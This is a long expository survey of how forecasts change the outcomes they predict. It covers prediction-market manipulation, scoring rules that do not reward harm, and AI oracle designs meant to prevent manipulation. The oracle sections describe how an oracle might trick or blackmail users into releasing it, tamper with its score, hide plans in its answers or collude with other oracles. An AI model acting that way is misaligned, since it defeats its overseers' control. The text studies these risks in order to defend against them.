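A prediction market can pay each trader the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one, as Hanson's decision markets do. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, call this a *market scoring rule*. With the Brier score, a trader who believes the event has probability p and moves the forecast from q to p expects a profit of (p − q)², which is the divergence between the old forecast and the trader's belief.

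A trader who fully controls the event can set p to 0 or 1, so the profit depends only on how wrong the current forecast turns out to be:

| Forecast before the trade | Profit from causing the event | Profit from preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

A lone forecaster paid by the Brier score has no reason to prefer either outcome, but a trader in a market earns most from the outcome that other traders consider least likely. If the market considers a product almost certain to ship on time, a trader earns almost nothing by helping it do so and a lot by sabotaging it. Under the logarithmic rule, the profit from causing the unexpected outcome grows without limit as the market's forecast approaches certainty.

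Much of a saboteur's profit comes from the other traders. The operator of a market scoring rule in effect pays the last trader and collects from the first, which limits its own loss. For example, a logarithmic market might start at 50% and pay each trader $1,000 times the change they make in the logarithmic score. Honest traders lower the forecast to 5%, which is correct as far as they know. A saboteur then raises it to 100% and causes the event, for a profit of $2,996. The operator loses $693 and the honest traders lose $2,303.

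On exchanges that match buyers with sellers, a trader's winnings come entirely from other traders. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs about 5 cents when traders consider the event 5% likely, so someone who can cause the event makes about 95 cents on each contract others will sell at that price.

### Rules that never reward harm

Shi and colleagues call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it gives nobody an incentive to take an action that harms the principal. For a yes-or-no question where the principal wants a yes, the condition is simple. Whatever the report r, a yes must pay at least as much as a no:

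S(r, 1) ≥ S(r, 0)

The difference between these two payments is G′(r), the slope of the convex function that generates the rule. The condition therefore also requires that an honest forecaster's expected score never fall as the good outcome becomes more likely.

The Brier score fails this test for every report below 0.5, because S(r, 1) − S(r, 0) = 2r − 1, which is negative there. The principal can fix this by adding a bonus that depends only on the outcome, which leaves the incentive for honesty unchanged. The difference is never below −1, so a one-point bonus for a yes outcome is just enough. This gives the rule Othman and Sandholm designed for advisers.

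| Probability after the forecaster acts | Expected Brier score | Expected score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 |

With more than two outcomes, alignment limits what the principal can learn. Suppose finishing a product early, on time or late is worth 2, 1 or 0 to the company, and for some report the rule pays the developer 1, 0.8 or 0. A risky plan with a 55% chance of finishing early and a 45% chance of finishing late is worth an average of 1.1 to the company but pays the developer an average of only 0.55. A safe plan, certain to finish on time, is worth 1 and pays 0.8, so the developer chooses it even though it is worse for the company. If finishing on time paid less than 0.5, the developer would sometimes choose a gamble that was worse for the company than the safe plan.

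If the developer might have any such choice, the payments for a given report must therefore rise linearly with the principal's utility. The rule can then strictly reward honesty only about expected utility, the same limit that Oesterheld and Conitzer found for advisers.

Limits on what the forecaster can do allow more varied rules, and Shi and colleagues extend their analysis to such cases. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, study a worker who forecasts when a task will be finished and who can delay it but can't finish sooner than their best effort allows. Under an ordinary squared-error penalty, a worker who forecasts ten days and finishes in seven does best by hiding the result for three days. Bacon and colleagues show that the aligned rules have the form

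S(x, r) = f(x) + G(r) + (x − r) · G′(r)

where x is the actual finishing time, r is the forecast, G is convex and f′(x) + G′(r) is never positive. The last condition ensures that finishing later never raises the score.

If every task takes at most 20 days, one such rule is 2rx − r² − 40x, where r is the forecast and x is the finishing time in days. The worker's best forecast is still the expected finishing time. After forecasting ten days, the worker scores −240 by finishing on day seven and −300 by waiting until day ten, so each day of delay lowers the score by 20 points. The principal can add a constant to make the scores positive. Bacon and colleagues apply the same kind of rule to the worker's manager, so that the two cannot gain by agreeing on a late date and then meeting it.

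### The cost of paying everyone who could do harm

A bonus for success cancels out in a prediction market, as it does in a decision market, so the principal must pay it separately to each trader. A trader who lowers the forecast from q to zero gains 2q more from a no than from a yes, so the bonus for a yes must be at least 2q. The principal can recover some of the bonus by charging an entry fee of q². With a bonus of 2q and this fee, the trader receives 2r − r² for a yes and −r² for a no, which is the full score a lone adviser would receive, regardless of what earlier traders reported.

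Suppose 50 employees each report a 90% chance that a product will ship on time, and it does. At $100 per point, each earns $99, for a total of $4,950. An ordinary market that started at 50% would pay at most $25 in total, because employees who leave the forecast unchanged earn nothing.

Shi and colleagues prove that this problem is general. With n agents, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost more than an ordinary one by a factor proportional to n. Chen and Pennock explain that each agent's benefit from the good outcome must exceed what that agent could gain in the market by preventing it. Coworkers therefore can't share one bonus if each of them could delay the product alone.

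A principal can always save money by shrinking the stakes, so a fair comparison requires both mechanisms to reward information equally. In a correction to their paper, Shi and colleagues measure this reward by how much an agent can lose by always giving the same dummy report. Under the Brier score, the safest dummy report is 0.5, which loses at most 0.25 compared with honesty. The bonus doesn't change this figure, so the extra $4,925 in the example adds no incentive for accuracy.

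The theorem covers markets in which each agent trades only once. Someone who can trade repeatedly may also bluff by moving the forecast the wrong way and then profiting from correcting the people they misled.

A company might be able to afford these bonuses for a small team, but a public exchange can't, because anyone can join and the exchange may learn little from traders' identities about who could affect the event. It also has no single principal whose preferences define a good outcome. Exchanges and regulators can instead restrict who may trade, or refuse to list events that one person can easily control.

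### Bets on what someone will say

On 30 October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Users of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had bet on which words speakers would use during the call. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) put the betting market at $84,000.

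Someone in Armstrong's position can settle such a bet with almost no effort or risk, so even a small profit would be enough of a motive for the speaker or for an assistant who drafts the closing remarks. Delaying a product takes time, and the developer may lose their job over it. The market can also fail as a forecast when the speaker holds no bet. Traders who had estimated what an earnings call would normally cover lost to those who held contracts on the listed words, and nobody could learn anything about Coinbase's business from the price.

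The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges that list such contracts. In September 2026, it warned platforms that they must address the heightened risk of manipulation before listing bets on whether a person will say certain words, interact with someone or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* that the agency's staff presume these contracts are open to manipulation and expect exchanges to make a "heightened showing" to list them.

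This puts the burden on the exchange before trading starts, which makes sense when the manipulation takes a few seconds and costs nothing. A rule that only bars the speaker from trading would not cover friends, colleagues or anyone else who could ask the speaker for a favour.

### Inside knowledge and altered records

Public discussion often groups people who cause an event with people who merely know about it. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), on the exchanges' efforts against insider trading, describes such trading as bets by people connected to the event. That description covers both a speaker who bets on their own words and an auditor who bets after seeing a company's accounts.

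In September 2026, a KPMG employee reportedly faced charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). The next month, *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was monitoring prediction markets for insider trading and fraud. Contracts on corporate earnings had raised new questions about which federal agency should oversee them.

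An auditor who bets on a client's earnings may betray the client's confidence and take money from less informed traders, but the bet does not change the earnings. The trade moves the price towards the truth, which is what a scoring rule rewards. A principal who wanted only an accurate forecast might welcome the trade, although the fear of trading against insiders can drive other traders away. When a trader causes the event, the price also becomes accurate, but only because the trader has made the outcome match the bet.

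Trading on inside knowledge can be hard to distinguish from bringing about an event to win a bet, because people who control an event usually know about it first. An executive might approve a merger for business reasons and then bet on it, or approve it in order to win the bet. The trades may look identical, so an investigator has to ask whether the executive would have made the same decision without the market.

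A trader can also change the record that settles the bet without changing the event. If a contract depends on the temperature at a weather station, someone could warm the sensor. The price would then be right about the reading but wrong about the weather, and scoring the forecasts against the official record would not reveal the problem. The exchange needs a second source, such as nearby stations, to detect it.

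Principal-aligned rules don't protect against false records, because they pay the bonus when a good outcome is recorded. A developer who earns a bonus for shipping on time has a reason to mark unfinished software as complete. Bacon and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that a worker can claim completion only when the task is finished, so a company that uses their rule has to inspect the work.

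## An AI oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. People act on its answers, so it can still change the events that decide its score. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the prediction counts as correct.

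In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that at least one of an oracle's possible answers would lead its users to release it from its restrictions, perhaps through trickery, bribery or blackmail. If release brings the highest possible reward, an oracle that maximises reward will give that answer whatever the question. Nobody knows whether such an answer exists, but Armstrong and O'Rourke reason that a design that works under this assumption should also work under milder ones.

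Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* is scored only on answers that nobody reads, so it has a reason to be accurate but no reason to manipulate its readers. Always shutting the oracle down before anyone read the answer would also remove the reason to manipulate, but it would leave the oracle no reason to be accurate.

### How the design works

Each question is a separate episode with five steps:

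1. The principal asks about a quantity F that an automatic system can measure later, such as a share price in three months' time.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*. It has a small probability, ε.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. The automatic system stores it, waits until F is known and pays the oracle S(F, o), where S is a strictly proper scoring rule.
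5. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the oracle gets zero and its episode ends. Only then do people read what it wrote.

The reward is therefore

R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it is not. The expected reward is

ε · E[S(F, o) | hidden]

Answers that people read add nothing to this sum. In a hidden episode, nobody sees o, so o can't affect F and the distribution of outcomes is fixed. The oracle therefore scores best by honestly forecasting F in the world where nobody reads its answer. A message designed to persuade people to release the oracle would earn nothing if they read it and score badly as a forecast if they didn't.

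The factor I is a scoring weight that doesn't depend on the report. It is statistically dependent on the outcome, because people who have read a forecast behave differently from people who haven't. The oracle therefore forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, not the average over the read and unread cases.

The reward for an answer that is read must be the same whatever the answer says and whatever happens next, though it doesn't have to be zero. *Understanding Agent Incentives* describes the draw as a coin flip between a "read mode", in which the oracle has no incentive to influence the world, and a "reward mode", in which it can't influence the world.

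### A forecast of a shortage

Suppose a hospital asks an oracle for the probability that the hospital will run short of a drug next winter. If nobody reads the forecast, the chance is 30%. If the pharmacists read a forecast of 20% or more, they order extra stock, which lowers the chance to 10%. If they read a lower forecast, they do nothing. The table compares an ordinary oracle, whose answers are always read and scored, with a counterfactual one.

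| Report | Chance of a shortage once read | Expected Brier score, ordinary oracle | Expected Brier score in a hidden episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| 30% | 10% | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| 40% | 10% | −0.18 | −0.22 |

The ordinary oracle scores best by reporting 20%, which is wrong whether or not anyone reads it. No published forecast could be accurate, as with the earlier forecasts of a patient's return to hospital. The counterfactual oracle scores best by reporting 30%. It always has an honest answer available, because its report doesn't affect what happens when nobody reads it.

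The 30% is the risk of a shortage if the pharmacists carried on without a forecast, which is what they need to know to decide whether to act. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks generally want predictions that will prove false because someone acted on them. But the pharmacists can't learn from the answer that their risk is now 10%, or that ordering more stock lowers it. Someone who ordered the extra stock and also bought shortage insurance based on the 30% would pay too much.

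It also makes the oracle look badly calibrated. If the hospital asks 1,000 such questions and hides 5% of the forecasts, shortages will follow about 95 of the 950 that people read and about 15 of the 50 that they don't. Only the hidden forecasts show whether the oracle is accurate.

The hospital can find out whether extra stock helps by experimenting in hidden episodes. It could toss a coin to decide whether to order, and ask for one forecast with the order and one without. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden.

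They also ran a small experiment with 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the companies' profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When people did see it, the profit was 70% of this figure plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network was trained to predict profits using only the episodes in which nobody saw the forecast. Its error fell to zero in those episodes, but not in the others. For a company that would have earned 6 without a public forecast, the network forecast 6, and the company earned 7.8 when people saw it. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5.

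The experiment confirms that a network can learn the right quantity from hidden episodes alone. It provides little evidence about manipulation, because the network could output only one number and had no model of its readers.

### Why the oracle must not know which answers are hidden

If the oracle knows that people will read a particular answer, it earns the same reward whatever it says. It then has no incentive to be honest, and any other motive, however weak, can determine what it reports. Labellers who recognise check questions are in the same position on ordinary items.

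The safest procedure is to make the draw after the oracle has answered, using a source of randomness that the oracle can't predict. The draw must also cover every kind of question. A principal may be reluctant to hide a forecast about a pandemic, for example, but if the principal never hides such forecasts, an oracle that knows this has no incentive to make them accurate.

The principal must also decide whether to hide the answer before seeing it. Suppose the hospital releases every forecast above 50% because it doesn't want to ignore a serious warning. Brier scores are never positive, so a released forecast, which earns zero, does better than a hidden one. An oracle that believes the probability is 30% would then report 51% or more to avoid being scored. Adding one point to every Brier score would remove that incentive but give the oracle a reason to keep its forecast hidden. An oracle that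 believes the probability is 60% would then report 50%, because any higher forecast would be released and earn nothing.

### Supervised learning on random episodes

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes the design in machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a training algorithm adjusts a model to bring its predictions closer to known correct answers. On this reading, hiding an answer means choosing that episode as a training example.

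Wei Dai identifies three essential features of the training. It is supervised, and the model's output stays isolated until the correct answer is known, so the output can't influence that answer. It continues while people use the model, so the model can adapt as the world changes. Its examples are a random sample of the questions people really ask.

The last feature comes from Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which proposes waiting until the system has handled an item before deciding whether to train on it. If the system can't predict that decision, it can't distinguish the training items from the others, so good behaviour on the training items should carry over to the rest.

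Training only on old records does not give this assurance. Suppose the hospital trains a model on records from winters before it had an oracle. The model might learn to forecast what happens when nobody reads its answer, or what happens in general, including the effects of its own forecasts. Both policies fit the old records equally well, because no forecast influenced those winters. Hidden episodes can distinguish the two, because a model that allows for its readers' reactions will be wrong when there are no readers.

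The assurance covers average behaviour, so it does not rule out rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000 and the principal hides 1% of answers, training will catch one about once in every million questions.

In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that a physical computer calculates the score, and a capable enough oracle might tamper with it. Christiano replied that the usual training algorithm, gradient descent, doesn't optimise for such tampering, so the question is what kind of model the training produces. Wei Dai accepted this but found the problem harder than he had first thought. A model that tries to minimise its error could change the correct answer if it found a way to, so the training would have to produce a model that ignores this possibility even when it exists.

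### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer and still scores all of them. The oracle must pick each answer from a list drawn up by the principal. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

Suppose the list contains ten companies and the principal wants to know whose shares will do best next week. The oracle's reward could be (10 − k)/9, where k is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The oracle gets 1 for choosing the best company, 0.78 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

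The safety argument assumes that every answer on the list is harmless, whatever the oracle's reason for choosing it. For longer lists, the principal might estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones. That estimate is hard to check, and an answer may be harmless in one situation but not in another.

The argument also assumes that the oracle cares only about the current question. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers. Using several oracles creates a similar risk. If the principal considers messages safe only up to 5 bits (32 possible answers), two such oracles can together choose among 1,024 messages that nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore finish scoring the first oracle before asking the second.

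Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers makes it hard for the oracle to persuade someone to release it, but does little to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If people trust an oracle that says a bank will fail, its answer could cause a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions for which reading the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The share-price question fails this test if investors rush to buy shares in whichever company the oracle names.

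In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask low-bandwidth and counterfactual oracles. His announcement, *Contest*, considers how to choose among a million research projects. A low-bandwidth oracle could name one project, which the principal would fund along with another chosen at random. The oracle would earn its reward if its choice did better after a year. The principal would ask a counterfactual oracle which project would most consistently beat the others, and would fund two random projects whenever the answer was hidden. This is much less practical, because a hidden episode has only a one in 500,000 chance of testing the project the oracle named.

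According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020), the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle were to ask what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. One of Wei Dai's entries asked the oracle to predict the highest-rated posts on a research forum over some future period, so that researchers could read them early. In a hidden episode, the researchers would write the posts as usual, and a program would measure how closely the prediction matched them.

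### Asking again, and reading other oracles

When the answer is hidden, the principal doesn't get the information it wanted and will be tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again because the first oracle may anticipate the repeated question.

The shortage example shows how badly this can turn out. Suppose the hospital hides 5% of answers and always asks a second counterfactual oracle when the first one's answer is hidden. The second oracle reports 30%, which the pharmacists read 95% of the time and then order extra stock. The chance of a shortage when the first answer is hidden is therefore

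0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 11%

The first oracle now scores best by reporting 11%. The pharmacists usually read this report, and when they do, they order nothing, which leaves a 30% chance of a shortage. The hospital has turned an accurate warning into false reassurance by asking again. Users can unintentionally cause the same problem by rephrasing a hidden question or splitting it into smaller ones.

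Competitors can also undo the design without communicating. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but that people will read the other's. The only stable pairs of forecasts are therefore fixed points. In the earlier bank-run example, two newspapers with such oracles could both settle on 90%, because when one forecast is hidden, depositors still read the other and panic.

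A single draw that hid every oracle's answer at once would solve this, but competing companies would have to agree to go without their forecasts at the same time. They would also have to agree on what counts as an oracle, since many ordinary programs and people make influential forecasts.

Armstrong later conceded, in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, that cooperating oracles could defeat both the counterfactual and the low-bandwidth designs. Two counterfactual oracles could each hide in their answers the plans for an AI system that would give the other the maximum reward. Each would benefit when its own answer went unread and people acted on the other's. Several low-bandwidth oracles could assemble such plans from short pieces.

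The counterfactual oracles could not negotiate or enforce this deal, so each would have to reason that the other, being similar, would make the same choice. Armstrong says whether they would reason this way depends on how they make decisions, what rewards they receive and what precautions their operators take. One commenter suggests that each oracle should forecast a world in which every system that reasons like it gives a blank answer. In that world the other oracle could not carry out its half of the deal, but the commenter admits it may be hard to define formally which systems reason alike.

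### Reward beyond the current question

Both designs depend on the oracle caring only about its score in the current episode. If it also cares about later scores, the answers that people read matter to it, because they influence what people ask next and how predictable the world will be. Rubi and Johannes note that an oracle that maximised its total accuracy would benefit from being asked many easy questions quickly, while one that minimised its total error would benefit from being asked no more questions.

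Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce such an oracle. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, Evan Hubinger argued that it could happen even if training never rewards it, because a system that cares about the future in general may be simpler than one whose concern stops at the end of an episode. Wei Dai thought that gradient descent would gradually remove any tendency to sacrifice the current score for later ones. Christiano said most algorithms in use are known to at least roughly optimise performance within an episode. Hubinger agreed that the choice of algorithm matters. Methods that keep whichever models perform best over many episodes directly reward long-term planning.

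Random hiding partly supports Wei Dai's argument. An oracle that can't tell which answers are hidden can't limit its manipulation to the ones people read, so training will penalise any manipulation that makes its answers less accurate. But it won't penalise manipulation that doesn't reduce accuracy, such as choosing between two equally accurate wordings for their effect on the reader.

### When the unread world is too different

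A random draw is meant to ensure that hidden and read episodes differ only in whether anyone reads the answer. This works well while the oracle is one source of information among many. But if a hospital comes to rely on it for every order, hiding an answer may cause confusion and delay. The oracle will then forecast the results of that confusion, and its forecast may be of little use for planning an ordinary winter.

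Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to the premise that nobody reads the answer. People who ask a question intend to read the answer, so the premise is false and the forecast "describes the wrong world". This objection is serious when people need to know their actual risk, but weaker when they are deciding whether to act on a warning.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle forecast what happens after people read its answer. Since several answers may then be accurate, he asks for a range set by a fixed rule, so that the oracle has nothing to choose. Under certain conditions, one end of the range is the probability without a forecast. The other is the fixed point reached by publishing that probability, replacing it with the probability that results, and repeating. In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 30% without a forecast. Publishing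 30% lowers it to 24.6%, publishing 24.6% lowers it to 19.5%, and so on towards 10%. The oracle would report "10% to 30%". To find this range, it must estimate how people would react to many reports it never makes, and no outcome can confirm those estimates.

### Few scores and slow learning

An oracle that learns only from hidden answers learns slowly. If the principal hides 1% of answers, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples, and people will read about 99,000 answers from a model that is still learning. Hiding more answers speeds up learning but makes the oracle less useful. Training must also wait for outcomes, which could take years for long-range forecasts.

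The principal can reduce the problem by training on old records first, then using hidden episodes to correct the result. It can also ask many questions in each episode and add up the scores, since Armstrong and O'Rourke place no limit on how much a counterfactual oracle may write. Rare scoring also weakens the penalty for misreporting, as paid labelling does, and neither step removes that problem.

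Later work on the design has been mainly theoretical. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents it as a diagram with two copies of the world, in which the real copy has no effect on the oracle's reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* replaces real hidden episodes with a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, and its oracle gives the answer that best predicts what happens in that model. The principal can then read every answer, but the learning system never observes what happens after a blank screen. The paper suggests learning from times when people received an answer to some unrelated question, which was as uninformative as a blank screen.

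*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly proposes asking an AI system for probabilities as if its output would be deleted. This is part of the Scientist AI proposal. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues base that proposal on training a predictor that is unlikely to develop preferences. The 2025 paper warns that if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, any probability could appear valid. Real hidden episodes take a lot of resources, but they provide outcomes to check the answers against.

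### Honest answers that do harm

Even if the oracle forecasts the unread world perfectly, its answer may be dangerous to read. One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed that, whenever the oracle's answer was hidden, the principal should wait a week and then write the most useful message it could to its past self. The oracle would predict that message. The entrant then pointed out a flaw. If a hostile AI system took control during that week, it could write the message instead, and an honest oracle would deliver that message to people in a world where the hostile system didn't yet exist.

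People who relied on oracles in this way could pass such a message back from much further in the future, because each oracle would predict a message that already contained the next oracle's prediction. Another participant replied that people should be able to gain enough power after an answer is hidden to prevent this from happening again. The entry's author then suggested that after hiding a forecast that looks N days ahead, people should use no oracles for N days, and that insurance could help compensate users for the lost answers. This rule breaks the chain, but a hostile system that arises within the first N days can still send a message back.

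Wei Dai's idea of predicting forum posts has a similar weakness, since an AI system might have written some of the posts to manipulate readers. He suggested using a private forum for a safety research team instead. Asking for a single number leaves much less room for a harmful message than asking for pages of text, but it gives up the most useful answers the contest produced. The 2025 paper on Scientist AI suggests that a second copy of the system judge whether revealing an answer would do harm, without letting it change the answer.

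## Training a predictor without rewarding the effects of its predictions

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it is scored only on answers that nobody reads. The principal must therefore leave some answers unread to get any scores. Alternatively, the principal can let people read every answer and have the training algorithm treat each outcome as a fact that the report could not have altered. The algorithm then moves the model towards the report that best fits that outcome.

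### Two ways to choose a report

In the earlier drift example, an event has a baseline probability of 0.8, and publishing a report r changes its probability to f(r) = 0.64 + 0.2r. Let S(r, q) be the expected score of report r when the event has probability q. A predictor that accounts for its own effect on the event maximises S(r, f(r)), which under the Brier score means reporting 0.9.

Retraining works differently. The principal publishes a report, observes the outcomes that follow, and then finds the best report for those outcomes:

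next report = the r that maximises S(r, f(previous report))

The previous report is already out, so f(previous report) is a fixed number during this search. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report is that number itself. Starting from 0.5, retraining gives:

| Round | Published report | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.788 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| 4 | 0.798 | 0.800 |

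Each round leaves a fifth of the previous distance to 0.8, because f has a slope of 0.2.

The slope of the expected Brier score shows what retraining leaves out. If the report's effect counts, the slope is

2(f(r) − r) + f′(r) · (2r − 1)

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards influence, and they cancel at 0.9. Retraining uses only the accuracy term, so it stops where f(r) = r.

Hardt, Mendler-Dünner, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic introduced the term *performatively stable* in 2020. A report is performatively stable if it is the best response to the outcome distribution it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper rule, the performatively stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

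### When retraining settles down

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the standard theorem on when retraining converges. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ as the model's parameters change, and its slope must change by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. The distribution of the data must shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the parameters. If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round shrinks the remaining distance to that point by at least a constant factor.

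For a single probability scored by the Brier rule, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that f never has a slope steeper than 1, up or down. The drift example meets it easily. The theorem does not cover large neural networks, because their loss does not curve upwards everywhere as their parameters change. According to *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), convergence is not guaranteed without this kind of curvature, even if the predictions have very little influence.

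The bank-run example violates this condition near 60%. Retraining repeatedly from a forecast of 50% gives 47.6%, 44.6%, 41.0% and eventually 10%. Starting from 70% gives 71.8%, 73.8% and eventually 90%. A forecast of 60% is also a fixed point, but after the slightest error, retraining moves away from it. The starting forecast therefore determines whether the principal ends up with a calm bank or a panic.

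Retraining sometimes never settles on one forecast. In the hospital example, the pharmacists respond to a forecast of 30% by ordering extra stock, which lowers the rate of shortages to 10%. Retraining then gives a forecast of 10%, the pharmacists order nothing extra, and the rate returns to 30%. If the hospital trained on all past winters instead, the forecast would hover around 20%, the level at which the pharmacists start to order more, and would be wrong by about ten points every winter. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps in outcomes are common in practice, because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

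Retraining converges more easily when only part of the data responds to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if only half of the data responds, retraining can still converge at twice the sensitivity. But the stable point then fits the mixture of responsive and unresponsive data, so it may be wrong for the people who do respond.

A stable report can also have a very poor score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the point with the highest expected loss. This happens with f(r) = 0.2 + 0.6r. Retraining converges to 0.5, where the expected Brier score is −0.25, and every other report scores better. A report of 1 raises the probability to 0.8 and has an expected score of −0.20. Someone who wants the lowest possible loss would call 0.5 a failure, but it is the right answer for a principal who wants a number it can rely on, since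 the report of 1 is wrong by 20 percentage points.

### Gradual learning, regret and small traders

Most AI training adjusts a model in small steps instead of solving for the best report each round. Suppose a model reports 0.9 in the drift example, which makes the event happen 82% of the time. After each outcome, training moves the report towards 1 if the event happened and towards 0 if it didn't, by an amount proportional to the error. On average, these adjustments move the report towards 0.82. At 0.8, the report equals the event's probability, so the adjustments cancel on average and the report stays there.

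Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such steps converge to a fixed point if they are small enough, the model starts close enough to it and the report's influence there is weak enough. Small steps can also help when people overreact to a report. Suppose f, which maps each report to the probability it produces, has a slope of −1.5 around a fixed point of 0.5. A report of 0.6 then produces a probability of 0.35. A fully retrained model would report 0.35, which produces a probability of 0.725, so the reports move further from 0.5 each time. If the model instead moves only halfway from its last report to the resulting probability, its next reports are 0.475, 0.506 and 0.498, which approach 0.5.

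The result depends on how the algorithm calculates its steps, even if the scoring rule and data source are the same. A policy-gradient method, common in reinforcement learning, tries different reports and makes the ones that scored well more likely. Each score includes the report's effect on the outcome, so this method reaches 0.9.

*No-regret learning* gives a similar contrast. Regret is the amount by which a competitor would have outscored the predictor. In Oesterheld and colleagues' setup, the competitor sees each published report and knows the probability it produces, but doesn't know the outcome and can't influence it. If the predictor always reports 0.9, the best competitor reports the resulting probability, 0.82, and gains 0.0064 a round, but it gains nothing if the predictor always reports 0.8. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under some continuity and boundedness conditions,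 average regret falls to zero exactly when the average prediction error does. Even then, the predictor may keep moving between several fixed points.

If the competitor's reports could change the outcomes, it would report 0.9 and beat the honest predictor by 0.006 a round. Minimising regret against such a competitor would again reward the predictor for influencing outcomes.

A prediction market can weaken the reward for influence by dividing it among many traders. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, each trader submits one forecast, and the public reacts to the average forecast, weighted by each trader's share of the capital. A trader with a small share can barely move the average, so their score depends almost entirely on accuracy. The table applies this model to the drift example, using the Brier score and traders who hold equal shares of the capital.

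| Number of traders | Each trader's best report | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.808 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.801 | 0.0006 |

The model assumes that everyone knows f, trades once and cares only about their own score. A trader with a large share can still distort the market forecast, even if every small trader is accurate. A hundred copies of one AI system that pooled their rewards would behave like a single large trader.

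### How model selection brings influence back

Even if no single training step rewards influence, a developer may train several models and keep the one that performs best. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this selection rewards influence.

In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next step. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. If that variance is above 0.25, a learner that plans ahead should make the false prediction.

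Ordinary gradient training passed the test. Each update used only the current error and treated the random numbers as fixed, so it never rewarded a prediction for making the next step easier. Adding *population-based training* often produced learners that made the false prediction. This method runs several learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, it compares their errors on the last step, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners that happened to make their own task easier had lower errors, so the method copied them.

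A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cares only about the present reward should defect every time. Some learners cooperated with their future selves, including some that used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made users' interests change earlier, faster and by a larger amount.

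Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that makes the next step easier then benefits whichever learner arrives next, not itself. Context swapping worked in both simple tests but not in the recommender simulation. The experiments show that selection can reward influence when gradient updates do not. Because they used tiny environments built to contain an opportunity for influence, they provide little evidence of how often it would happen in a commercial system.

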